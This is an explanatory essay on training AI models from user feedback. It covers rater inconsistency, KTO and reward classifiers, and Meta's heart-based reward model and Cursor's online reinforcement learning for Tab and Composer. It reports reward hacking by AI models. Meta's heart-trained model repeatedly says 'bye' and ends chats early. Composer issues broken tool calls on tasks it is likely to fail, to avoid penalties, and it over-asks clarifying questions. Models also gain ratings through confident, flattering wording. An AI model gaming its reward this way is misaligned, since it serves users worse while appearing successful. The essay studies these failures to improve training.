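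People are also inconsistent when they judge current AI assistants. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a person, ten participants compared pairs of answers and then did so again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When they had originally called an answer only "slightly better", they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%), not much better than chance, compared with about 74% of the remaining cases. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but the researchers considered the slight preferences too unreliable to use in their tests of reward models. A thumbs rating would not distinguish slight preferences from strong ones, because people press the same button for both.

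One explanation is that people often have no settled opinion until somebody asks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question again months later. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on human judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish between people who have no opinion but answer anyway and people who form one on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. The second kind of answer still carries some information, but it could have been different in another setting.

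In two existing collections of ratings, leaving out the raters who contradicted themselves most changed the majority's view of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If their inconsistency had been random, leaving them out should have kept the averages roughly the same. But people who rate inconsistently may also hold different views about harm, which could explain some of the change. Leaving them out would then remove those views along with the noise.

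### Reasons that people invent afterwards

Products often ask for a reason only after the user has given a rating. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how closely such reasons relate to the original choice. Fifty people read pairs of AI answers and chose the better one in each pair, and the next page asked them why. Four times per person, that page secretly presented the rejected answer as their choice.

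Participants did not report 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer linking the name Lucifer to the brightness of Venus. The next page instead showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for providing "specific and accurate information".

This doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary. The second page showed only one answer, so people had to remember unfamiliar text, and they had little reason to suspect a trick. Some gave reasons that fit their real choice even though they hadn't reported the swap. Others wrote convincing explanations for a choice they never made. Likewise, the reason someone picks from a complaint menu may be a plausible guess about their own reaction.

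Wu also found that unreliable judgements are easy to miss in training. He trained reward models on an existing set of preferences after reversing some of them. Reversing 10% reduced the smaller model's accuracy on held-out pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, but it also narrowed the gap between the model's scores for good and bad answers. That gap halved when he reversed 16% of the preferences for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

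When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart, the damage was much worse and the gap nearly disappeared. Random reversals therefore understate the problem if people are least consistent about such pairs, as they were in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

### Why people disagree

Two people may disagree because one of them was careless or because they are judging different things. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which might mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each of them could apply their own meaning consistently, so removing inconsistent raters would not reduce this kind of disagreement.

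When people's ratings disagree, how a company should respond depends on the reason. If people want different things, the company could let them choose different styles of answer. If they understand the question differently, it should ask a clearer question. A thumbs up has no stated meaning, so mixed ratings could reflect differences in taste or in how people understand the button.

Raters also agree more about faults that are easy to recognise, such as a refusal, than about those that take work to check, such as a factual error. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, paid crowdworkers to check AI answers for ten kinds of error. The workers' agreement, on a scale similar to kappa, was 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error.

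### Confident wording and hidden errors

Hosking and colleagues then asked a separate group of crowdworkers to rate the same answers from 1 to 5, by whatever standards they liked, to see how these errors affected people's overall opinion. Refusals lowered the ratings most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of what the user had written lowered them much less, so training a model on the overall ratings would discourage refusals more than making things up.

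The researchers suspected that confident wording made errors harder to spot. They told models to answer cautiously or authoritatively, hid these instructions from the crowdworkers, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Answers in which crowdworkers reported a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
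| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers and the most in the cautious ones, when the reverse was true. They had also been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, an instruction an ordinary user wouldn't have.

Caution didn't necessarily make the models more knowledgeable, since their cautious answers tended to be shorter and contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their own checks weren't fully independent. The models also date from 2023, so their error rates are weak evidence about current assistants. The danger for training remains, though, because answers that sounded more confident tended to get higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. If users reward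 confidence and can't see the errors that come with it, a model can improve its ratings by sounding more certain.

Hosking and colleagues found some signs of this in Llama 2, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model when the two had similar quality ratings. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways.

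One study found that the rating form itself changed people's opinions. When crowdworkers had to check for specific errors before giving an overall rating, the rating reflected those errors more closely. A product that asked "Did you check the facts?" before showing the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons might therefore get different ratings for the same answers, although many users would probably skip the question.

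*Search Arena* (2025) examined people's choices between answers from AI models that search the web. People preferred answers with more citations. Irrelevant citations (coefficient of 0.27) helped an answer almost as much as citations that supported its claims (0.29), and citations that contradicted the claims had no significant effect. People seem to have taken the presence of sources as a sign of accuracy without reading them.

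Users of *SciArena* (2025), a site that compares AI answers to questions about scientific literature, did better. They favoured citations that supported the claims, marked answers down for irrelevant ones, and had a weaker preference for long answers than Search Arena's voters. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reanalysed SciArena's votes and found that people preferred fewer but more varied citations. People who ask about scientific papers may be more used to checking references, or the site may encourage more careful reading. Either way, how well votes track accuracy depends on who is voting and what they are voting on.

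Users can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct answers. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people decided whether to accept a chatbot's answers. When the chatbot was right, those who thought the question was difficult for a chatbot were much more likely to reject its answer and get the question wrong. In a product, some users might press thumbs down for the same reason. A company that assumed every complaint pointed to a real error would then train its model away from correct answers.

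### Feedback written in the conversation

Many people who never touch a feedback button tell the assistant directly that it has made a mistake. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection. After they removed offensive and non-English conversations, 223 remained. They found explicit feedback in 77 of these, and describe the overall share as about 30%. They sorted the 101 feedback comments into one positive and four negative kinds.

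| Kind of comment | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted…" | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "No, I wanted you to…" | 18 |
| Pointing out an error without correcting it | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praise | "Thank you!" | 9 |

Only the fourth and fifth kinds resemble a thumbs down and a thumbs up. The others contain at least some information about what the user wanted. In the most common kind, the user asks again in different words without saying what was wrong with the first answer, so a company has to compare the two requests to work it out.

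It can also be hard to tell a complaint from a new question. One user asked an assistant how it worked, got an answer, and then asked whether they could run it on their own computer. The software that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used to find feedback marked the second question as a request for clarification, but the researchers had considered it a new request. The software flagged 134 comments in the sample as feedback and was right about 58 of them, or 43%. It also missed 43 of the 101 feedback comments that the researchers had found. Later models are probably better at this, but the boundary between a complaint and a new question is still unclear.

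The researchers nevertheless ran the software on the whole collection and found about 174,000 comments. They trained a model with seven billion parameters on roughly 8,400 answers that users had praised. GPT-4 rated its answers above those of the model without this training 78% of the time. When the researchers trained on the same number of randomly chosen chats instead, the figure was 75%. As with the five-star translations on eBay, most of the benefit came from training on examples of the right kind of text, and people's approval added only a little.

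### Are comments useful for training?

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* is more sceptical about such comments. It examines some of the prompts behind the praise and finds that people often thanked a model for going along with an improper request. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, where many people come to test models, some users praised a model to encourage it to do something harmful. Training on that praise would reward the model for giving in. In WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models, praise tended to follow clear and demanding requests. Whether praise is a good sign may therefore depend on the product.

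The researchers also tested complaints by having GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, write new answers to replace the ones users had complained about. It was given only the user's original request for one set and the complaint as well for the other. The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set and tested them on MT-Bench, which has short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder ones. GPT-4 scored the results.

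| Model and source of the complaints | MT-Bench, without complaint → with complaint | WildBench, without complaint → with complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Including the complaint helped in three of four cases on the short questions and hurt in all four on the harder ones. The researchers suggest that the harder questions already contain clear instructions. A model that has learned to guess what users want but haven't said may follow such instructions less closely.

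They also tried a method closer to training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, ignoring what the comments said and making praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely. Vicuna's score on the harder questions fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with comments from LMSYS and to 24.3 with those from WildChat. Mistral barely changed with the LMSYS comments but improved considerably with the WildChat ones.

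Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend replied in September 2026 with *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, where they argue that comments do help and that automated judges fail to detect the improvement. They gave models 1,000 answers from real conversations and asked them to improve each one, once with the user's complaint and once without it. Another model then decided whether each new answer had dealt with the complaint, and an AI judge compared the two new answers without seeing the complaint.

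| Result on real conversations | Large model (Gemini 3 Flash) | Small model (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem fixed without the complaint | 70% | 26% |
| Problem fixed with the complaint | 89% | 53% |
| Judge's preference for the answer with the complaint, when only that answer fixed the problem | 34% | 54% |

For the large model, the judge usually picked the answer that hadn't fixed the problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think style influenced its choice. In a separate analysis of answers with planted errors, models that saw a complaint made more changes to the facts and logic, while those that didn't made more to tone and layout. The researchers also suspect that a model has trouble recognising a correction it couldn't have made itself. When the large model was the judge, it chose the right answer 88% of the time for problems it could solve unaided, but 72% of the time for problems it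 could solve only with a complaint.

### How well the reply holds up

The results on real conversations depend on knowing which answers fixed the problem, and the automated measure of that is weak. When humans checked a sample of its decisions, their agreement with it had a kappa of only 0.24, about the same as for the two reviewers who agreed on 76% of answers when chance alone would have produced 68%. The measure may be better than 0.24 suggests, because kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high if nearly every case gets the same label. But some of the answers in the table's last row may not have been fixed, or the other answer may have been fine, and in those cases the judge would have been right to prefer the other answer.

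The comparison also favors the version of the model that had read the user's comment, because it measures whether an answer did what the comment requested, and the other version hadn't seen the comment. The version that had read it can therefore score higher even if its answer is no better overall. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that addressing a comment doesn't guarantee that the underlying problem is solved.

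Answers with deliberately planted errors, such as a missing step or a reversed condition in a program, provide better evidence because the correct fix was known. Humans agreed well with the automated measure on these answers (kappa 0.81). Complaints raised the share of fixed answers from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 49% to 81% for the small one. When only the answer with the complaint was right, the judge preferred it 55% of the time for the large model and 81% for the small one. So the judge did overlook real corrections, but much less often for the small model, whose unsolved problems were easier for it to judge.

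*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* partly supports this. It used a reward model to compare answers written with and without the user's complaint. The reward model scored the answer that used the complaint higher only 19% of the time when it wasn't shown the complaint, and 48% of the time when it was. Withholding the complaint therefore explained much of the apparent failure, but including it still didn't make the reward model favour those answers.

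The 2026 results also cover a selected group of comments. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed praise, then used a model to judge whether each complaint would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. The model accepted only 47.9% of the complaints. A human reviewer checked a sample of these decisions and considered 86% correct. The model rejected complaints like one from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan. Remembering this preference would help that user, but a model trained on the complaint might give everyone vegan recipes.

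The two teams also tested different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed a model one complaint and asked it to fix one answer, without any training. They expect the benefit to carry over to training but didn't test this. In the earlier study, the models that scored lower on hard questions had been trained on thousands of answers rewritten in response to complaints. GPT-4 scored those tests, so flaws in its judging may explain some of the drop, but nobody has shown that they explain all of it. There is good evidence that a specific complaint helps a model correct a real error, but much weaker evidence that training on large numbers of unfiltered complaints makes a model better.

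### What a click loses compared with a sentence

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also measured how much the detail in a complaint matters. They gave the models complaints with three levels of detail about a smaller set of answers with planted errors. The table shows how much each level raised the share of answers the models fixed, in percentage points, compared with no complaint.

| What the complaint contained | Large model | Small model |
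|---|---|---|
| Only that the answer was wrong | +3.4 | +10.3 |
| What the problem was | +6.3 | +16.7 |
| How to fix it | +9.3 | +31.6 |

A bare "wrong" produced roughly a third of the benefit of a full correction. A thumbs down in a real product probably contains less information, because the complaints in this test were written by a model that already knew about the planted error, so "wrong" always referred to a real mistake. A user's thumbs down might mean that the answer was wrong, too long or, for a recipe, not vegan. Real users also seldom provide a full correction. Only 18 of the 101 comments in the 2024 sample both pointed out an error and said something about the fix.

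A company can also check a written comment more thoroughly than a click. If a user writes that the meeting is on Tuesday, not Thursday, a reviewer can look at the original request and see who was right. The reviewer can set aside the vegan request as a personal preference and discard praise for a harmful answer. If those three users had only clicked a thumb, the company would have two thumbs down and one thumbs up, and would have to guess the reasons from the conversations.

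Written comments have their own weaknesses. People can misremember why they disliked an answer, and software can mistake a new question for a complaint.

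## Turning clicks into a reward

Suppose someone reads an answer from a Meta chatbot, presses no feedback button and sends another message two minutes later. Two teams at Meta would label this answer differently. Nie and colleagues, who worked on AI characters, trained a model to predict whether users continue the conversation, and they would count the answer as a success because the user replied within ten minutes. Han and colleagues, who worked on the Meta AI assistant, would label it 0 because the user didn't give it a heart.

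Neither label is a mistake, but they would train a model in different directions. The same clicks can teach a model different things, depending on which actions engineers count, what number they assign to each, what they do when the user does nothing, and how much weight they give the result.

### Why single ratings don't fit methods built on pairs

The standard ways of training on human judgements start from pairs of answers to the same prompt. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which people's preference depends on the difference between two scores:

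probability of preferring A to B = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t), which turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Engineers adjust a reward model until its scores fit people's recorded choices as closely as possible. A popular alternative, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses the same pairs to adjust the chat model without a separate reward model.

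Because a comparison depends only on the difference between two answers, anything that affects both equally cancels out. If the user was in a good mood or had just said goodbye, both answers benefit equally. A thumbs rating covers only one answer, so these effects don't cancel. If one user gives a joke a thumbs up and another gives an explanation of tax law a thumbs down, the ratings don't show whether the joke was good or whether people simply enjoy jokes more than tax law.

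Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single answers instead of pairs. They kept one answer at random from each pair in a public Anthropic dataset and labelled it 1 if people had preferred it and 0 if they had rejected it. The reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at picking the better answer in new pairs than a model trained on full pairs in the standard way, and the gap shrank with more data.

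This test was easier than learning from real clicks. Random selection gave the good and bad answers the same mix of prompts, whereas real hearts cluster in emotional conversations. Also, someone had compared every answer labeled 0 with another and rejected it, while in real click data a 0 only means that the user left the answer unmarked.

### Predicting the click

One way to use single ratings is to train a classifier that predicts the click. It reads a conversation and an answer, and outputs p, the estimated probability that the user will click. If y is 1 when the user clicked and 0 when they didn't, the cross-entropy loss for that answer is:

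loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The loss is small when the prediction is close to what the user did and large when it is confidently wrong. If the user clicked, a prediction of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and a prediction of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. Training adjusts the classifier to lower the average loss over all the examples.

Suppose two in every 1,000 answers of a certain kind get a click. The average loss for those answers is lowest when the classifier predicts 0.002, so the classifier learns how often people click on answers of that kind. That rate is only an indirect measure of how good the answers are. When engineers use the prediction p as a reward, they train the chat model to write answers that people click on.

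*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) gives a mathematical reason to expect that a classifier trained on thumbs up and thumbs down can replace paired comparisons. If engineers build the classifier from the chat model itself, its cross-entropy loss is an upper bound on the loss that DPO would minimise, so reducing the first limits the second. But the paper calls it implausible that thumbs-up and thumbs-down answers come from the same kinds of prompts, and it adds a step to correct for the difference.

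### Training directly on good and bad labels

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains the chat model directly on answers labelled good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) named the method in *KTO* after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. The simulations in which training on user feedback produced manipulation also used KTO.

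For each rated answer, KTO compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before the training began:

r = log(probability of the answer under the new model ÷ its probability under the old model)

A positive r means that training has made this answer more likely. KTO then compares r with a reference point z, which measures how far the model has moved from the old one overall (formally, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them). The value of an answer depends on its label:

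value of a good answer = w₁ × σ(β(r − z))

value of a bad answer = w₂ × σ(β(z − r))

loss = average of (weight for the answer's label − value of the answer)

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much good and bad labels count, and β sets how quickly the value levels off. To lower the loss, training has to make good answers more likely, and bad ones less likely, relative to the model's overall shift. In effect, z takes the place of the second answer in a pair. If training made cheerful text more likely after every prompt, z would rise along with r and the loss would fall little.

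Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO on existing collections of human preferences, none of which came from people pressing buttons in a product. In one test, they kept only one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting model's answers beat the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for a model trained with DPO on the full pairs. The margins of error overlap, so KTO at least matched DPO with much less data. In another test, KTO still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers.

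The weights matter most when good and bad labels are unequal in number. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good labels between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones. In the earlier invented example, the company had 450 approvals and 300 complaints, so equal weights already fit the rule. After the second screen cut the complaints to 100, each complaint would need 3 to 4.5 times the weight of an approval. This would restore the total influence of complaints but also amplify whichever ones got past the second screen. For tasks where avoiding harm is more important, such as preventing toxic answers, they suggest giving bad labels more total weight than good ones.

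KTO also gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the current model. An example has the most influence when r is close to z. When β(r − z) is 4 or −4, its influence is about 7% of the maximum. This helps when the label is a mistake, and real feedback contains many mistakes. But if training has already made a model much more likely to flatter people, a correct thumbs down on flattery has little effect, because KTO treats it the same way as a mistaken label.

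Contradictory ratings raise a similar problem because KTO, with equal weights, moves towards whatever the majority prefers. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't fit many theories of fairness. The flattering advice in the earlier example got about 50 approvals and two complaints, so KTO would reinforce it.

### Meta's heart model

Han and colleagues chose the first approach, a classifier, and built it from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It takes up to ten turns of conversation as input and estimates the chance that a response will get a heart.

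Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages had a heart, so a random sample of a million would contain about 1,000 with hearts. A classifier could then be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. To give the classifier more examples of hearts, the team raised their share to 10%, or 100,000 of the million training examples. The rest were labeled 0.

This makes the classifier's scores much higher than the real chance of a heart. In the training data, there was one heart for every nine unmarked messages, compared with one for every 999 in production. If the team dropped unmarked messages at random, the odds of a heart in production are 111 times lower than the classifier's score implies:

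real chance of a heart = s / (s + 111 × (1 − s)), where s is the score

A score of 0.5 therefore means that a message has about a 0.9% chance of getting a heart, which is nine times the average. A score of 0.1 means a 0.1% chance, and a score of 0.9 means a 7.5% chance.

The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so it makes no difference when engineers only want to pick the best of several answers. But it matters if they set a threshold, because an engineer who treated 0.5 as "users will probably love this" would be wrong by a factor of more than 50.

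On new data, the classifier scored a message with a heart higher than an unmarked one 85% of the time. These messages came from different conversations, so some of this accuracy may come from recognising the kinds of conversation in which people give hearts rather than better answers.

### What silence teaches

The label 0 doesn't separate users who disliked an answer from those who liked it and did nothing. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe a click as the product of two things:

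click = preference × action

Preference is 1 if the user liked the answer, and action is 1 if the user is inclined to act on it, for instance by copying it. A click happens only if both are 1. An answer without a click could be one the user liked but wasn't inclined to act on, or one they disliked, whether or not they were inclined to act.

Counting every answer without a click as a negative would do limited harm if all satisfied users were equally likely to click. The scores would be far too low, but better answers would still get higher ones. The order can change when satisfied users click more often on some kinds of answer than on others. Suppose a spreadsheet formula satisfies 90% of users, and 0.05% of those give it a heart. A warm goodbye satisfies only 60%, but 0.3% of those give it a heart. The formula's heart rate is 0.045% and the goodbye's is 0.18%, so a well-trained classifier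 would score the goodbye four times as high.

Wang and colleagues propose estimating separately whether a user likes an answer and whether the user would act, then counting each unmarked answer as partly liked and partly disliked. Suppose their method estimates an 80% chance that the user liked an answer and a 10% chance that the user would act. Before we know whether the user clicked, the chance of "liked but did nothing" is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, and the chance of "disliked" is 20%. Without a click, only these two possibilities remain, so the chance that the user liked the answer is 72 / 92, or 78%. The method counts the answer as 78% of a good example and 22% of a bad one, whereas Meta's labels would count it as entirely bad.

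To test this, Wang and colleagues used three datasets in which people or AI models had already judged every answer. They hid most of the judgements to imitate users who seldom click, trained reward models on the rest, and compared the models' predictions with the original judgements. In the table, a score of 1 means the predictions were perfect, and 0 means they were no better than guessing the average.

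| Treatment of unmarked answers | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| All count as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| All count as disliked, with inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Divided between liked and disliked | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Inverse propensity weighting, the remedy from recommender systems, helped little here because it still treated a missing click as disapproval. Dividing the unmarked answers helped most when users rarely clicked. On UltraFeedback, the gap between the best and the simplest method was about 0.65 when 10% of satisfied users clicked, and 0.10 when 90% did.

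Meta's hearts are far rarer than any feedback in these tests, so the simulations may understate the problem there. They may also overstate how well the solution works, because real users' willingness to click could follow patterns that the simulation lacked. The method is unbiased only if its estimates of preference and action are correct, and clicks alone reveal only their product. It also assumes that everyone who clicks liked the answer.

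### What changed when Meta trained on hearts

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. Each version wrote four answers to each prompt, and the team updated it on the highest-scoring one. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the original model. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three versions, and only the weight of the heart reward varied. The team then randomly assigned each user to one version.

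| Result | No heart reward | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in live use | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals in tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gain in hearts was small in absolute terms. For every million prompts, the version without the heart reward got about 1,000 hearts, and the two versions with it got about 1,097 and 1,280. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%.

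The team reports that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score's zero point is arbitrary, but the second fall was more than three times the first. Tripling the heart weight roughly tripled both the benefit and the loss in helpfulness. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on expert annotators' choices, so it measures helpfulness by their standards and not necessarily by users'.

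The versions trained on hearts changed most visibly in tone. They sounded more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their answers stayed about the same length. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions and said goodbye much more often. When a user greeted the assistant, one version replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. When a user typed gibberish, the version with the highest heart weight repeatedly said "bye". Han and colleagues regard this as reward hacking. They saw no such repetition at a heart weight of 0.1, although "bye" was already almost three times as common.

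### Why farewells won

Because people often used hearts to end a chat, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. In most of these conversations, the user had presumably decided to leave before the assistant said goodbye. But the classifier learned only from single answers, and a farewell is an easy feature to detect. Had it learned from pairs, both answers would have followed the same parting message from the user, and a farewell would have had less of an advantage.

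Follow-up questions had the opposite problem. Someone who answers a question is continuing the conversation but may be too busy typing to react to the message that asked it, in which case the heart data records that message as a 0.

Farewells can explain very little of the rise in hearts. The version with the highest heart weight produced about 20,800 more messages containing "bye" per million than the version without the reward. If each of them was twice as likely as an average message to get a heart, they would have added about 21 hearts, out of a total gain of 280. Even that may be an overestimate, since users probably don't like getting a goodbye in reply to a greeting. The change in tone is a more likely cause of most of the gain. The farewells spread because they raised the classifier's score, whether or not users gave them hearts.

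Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, instead of combining the rewards with weights. An assistant could still say goodbye when the user is leaving, but would gain nothing by doing so mid-conversation.

### False answers and proper refusals

The heart classifier was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues read the messages with hearts and found that people rewarded factual answers only when the answers seemed correct to them, so a convincing error can also get a heart. The team concluded that the classifier was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

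It also tended to give low scores to refusals, even proper ones, because people seldom react warmly when an assistant turns them down. The team tried removing examples that rewarded unsafe answers, but this barely helped, so they kept the examples and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them. This only partly worked, as safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both versions trained on hearts.

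Annotators' judgements don't prevent this kind of over-training. Nie and colleagues based their reward mainly on the choices of trained annotators, yet the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9% in the live test of their character model's twelfth version. The reward model had preferred that version's answers to the previous version's an unusually high 70.7% of the time on prompts from ordinary users, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testing. The team now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning sign. Engineers training on hearts could similarly check the classifier's scores against independent judgements of the same answers.

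### The case for hearts

Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from the public's, while hearts at least come from the people who use the product. They don't claim that a heart directly measures satisfaction.

They also found that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in a user's heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of returning, compared with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down. The analysis controlled for how much people used the assistant on the first day.

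This link doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people return. Someone who enjoys talking to an AI may both give hearts and come back. The link is also small. If half of users normally return, 8% higher odds would raise that to about 52%. If the heart ratio is a share of all messages, a 10-percentage-point increase is 100 times the average of 0.1%. The most successful version raised the heart rate by less than 0.03 percentage points. Even if hearts did cause people to return, that increase would raise their odds of returning by only about 0.02%.

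The other evidence is the 0.95 correlation between the classifier's scores and changes in hearts in live tests. That correlation came from ten model versions that engineers had not trained on hearts, so it didn't show whether the scores would stay accurate once a model trained on them. The scores stayed fairly accurate in the two versions trained on hearts. Their average scores rose by 18% and 33%, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%.

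The classifier can therefore predict hearts even for a model that has learned to exploit it, but it can't show whether more hearts are a good thing. Han and colleagues accept that the classifier by itself would mainly reward a positive tone.

### How Cursor scores a suggestion

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, also trains on users' behaviour, but its users usually find out sooner whether the product worked. It first used the method on Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer can press the Tab key to accept the suggestion, or ignore it and keep typing.

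Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model gets the most reward by making a suggestion above that threshold and staying silent below it. If Cursor had chosen rewards of 0.5 for an accepted suggestion and −0.5 for a rejected one, the threshold would be 50%. The model would then learn to interrupt programmers less, even if they accepted and rejected exactly the same suggestions.

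The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had to dismiss far fewer.

### How Composer learned to avoid penalties

Composer, Cursor's model for larger programming tasks, writes edits, reads files and runs commands. Jackson and colleagues (2026) report that each five-hour cycle of training, testing and release uses billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from users' sessions.

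Speed matters because the rewards apply to the version of the model that users tried. If engineers kept training on old responses, they might keep correcting a behavior that the model no longer showed. Jackson and colleagues warn that this would make over-training more likely. Even with fresh data, the rewards are so noisy that each update needs a very large batch.

Two of the scoring rules had effects that Cursor didn't want. The first concerned tool calls, the commands a model issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward.

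A hypothetical example shows why training favored broken calls. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and Composer succeeds at a certain kind of task 20% of the time. An honest attempt then has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a broken call gets no reward, positive or negative. Training makes honest attempts at hard tasks less likely but does not directly discourage broken calls, so broken calls become a larger share of what the model does. This can happen without the model understanding the reward scheme. Cursor fixed the problem by treating broken calls as negative examples.

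Under the second rule, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could be penalised for bad code but not for code it hadn't written. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't discourage it from asking too often. Without a change, the share of requests that led to an edit would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised, though it hasn't published the new rule.

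Meta's reward halved the number of follow-up questions and Cursor's increased it, but neither measured whether the user needed a question. One question would have prevented the Excel macro from deleting the user's data. A reward based on hearts might have discouraged that question, but Cursor's original rule would have encouraged it along with many unnecessary ones.

### Do real users expose the tricks?

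Cursor A/B tested an improved version of Composer 1.5. Edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor reports no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are close to what the training rewarded, so they show that the method achieved its aim but aren't independent evidence that the code was better.

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live responses gives a model more ways to cheat, because every step from collecting the data to calculating the reward can have a loophole. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and object when that work goes wrong. Each attempted hack therefore becomes "a bug report" that engineers can use to improve the training.

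Cursor is reporting on its own product, and its two examples give this argument only modest support. It found the excess of clarifying questions by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and it doesn't explain how it found the broken tool calls. It doesn't say that users' complaints revealed either problem.

The argument also depends on a condition that Jackson and colleagues state, that the reward "truly captures what users want". Programmers soon notice when a command fails or an edit never arrives, but they may keep code with a security flaw for years, and that edit counts as a success until someone finds the flaw. Users are even less likely to penalize an assistant for bad advice about their relationships.

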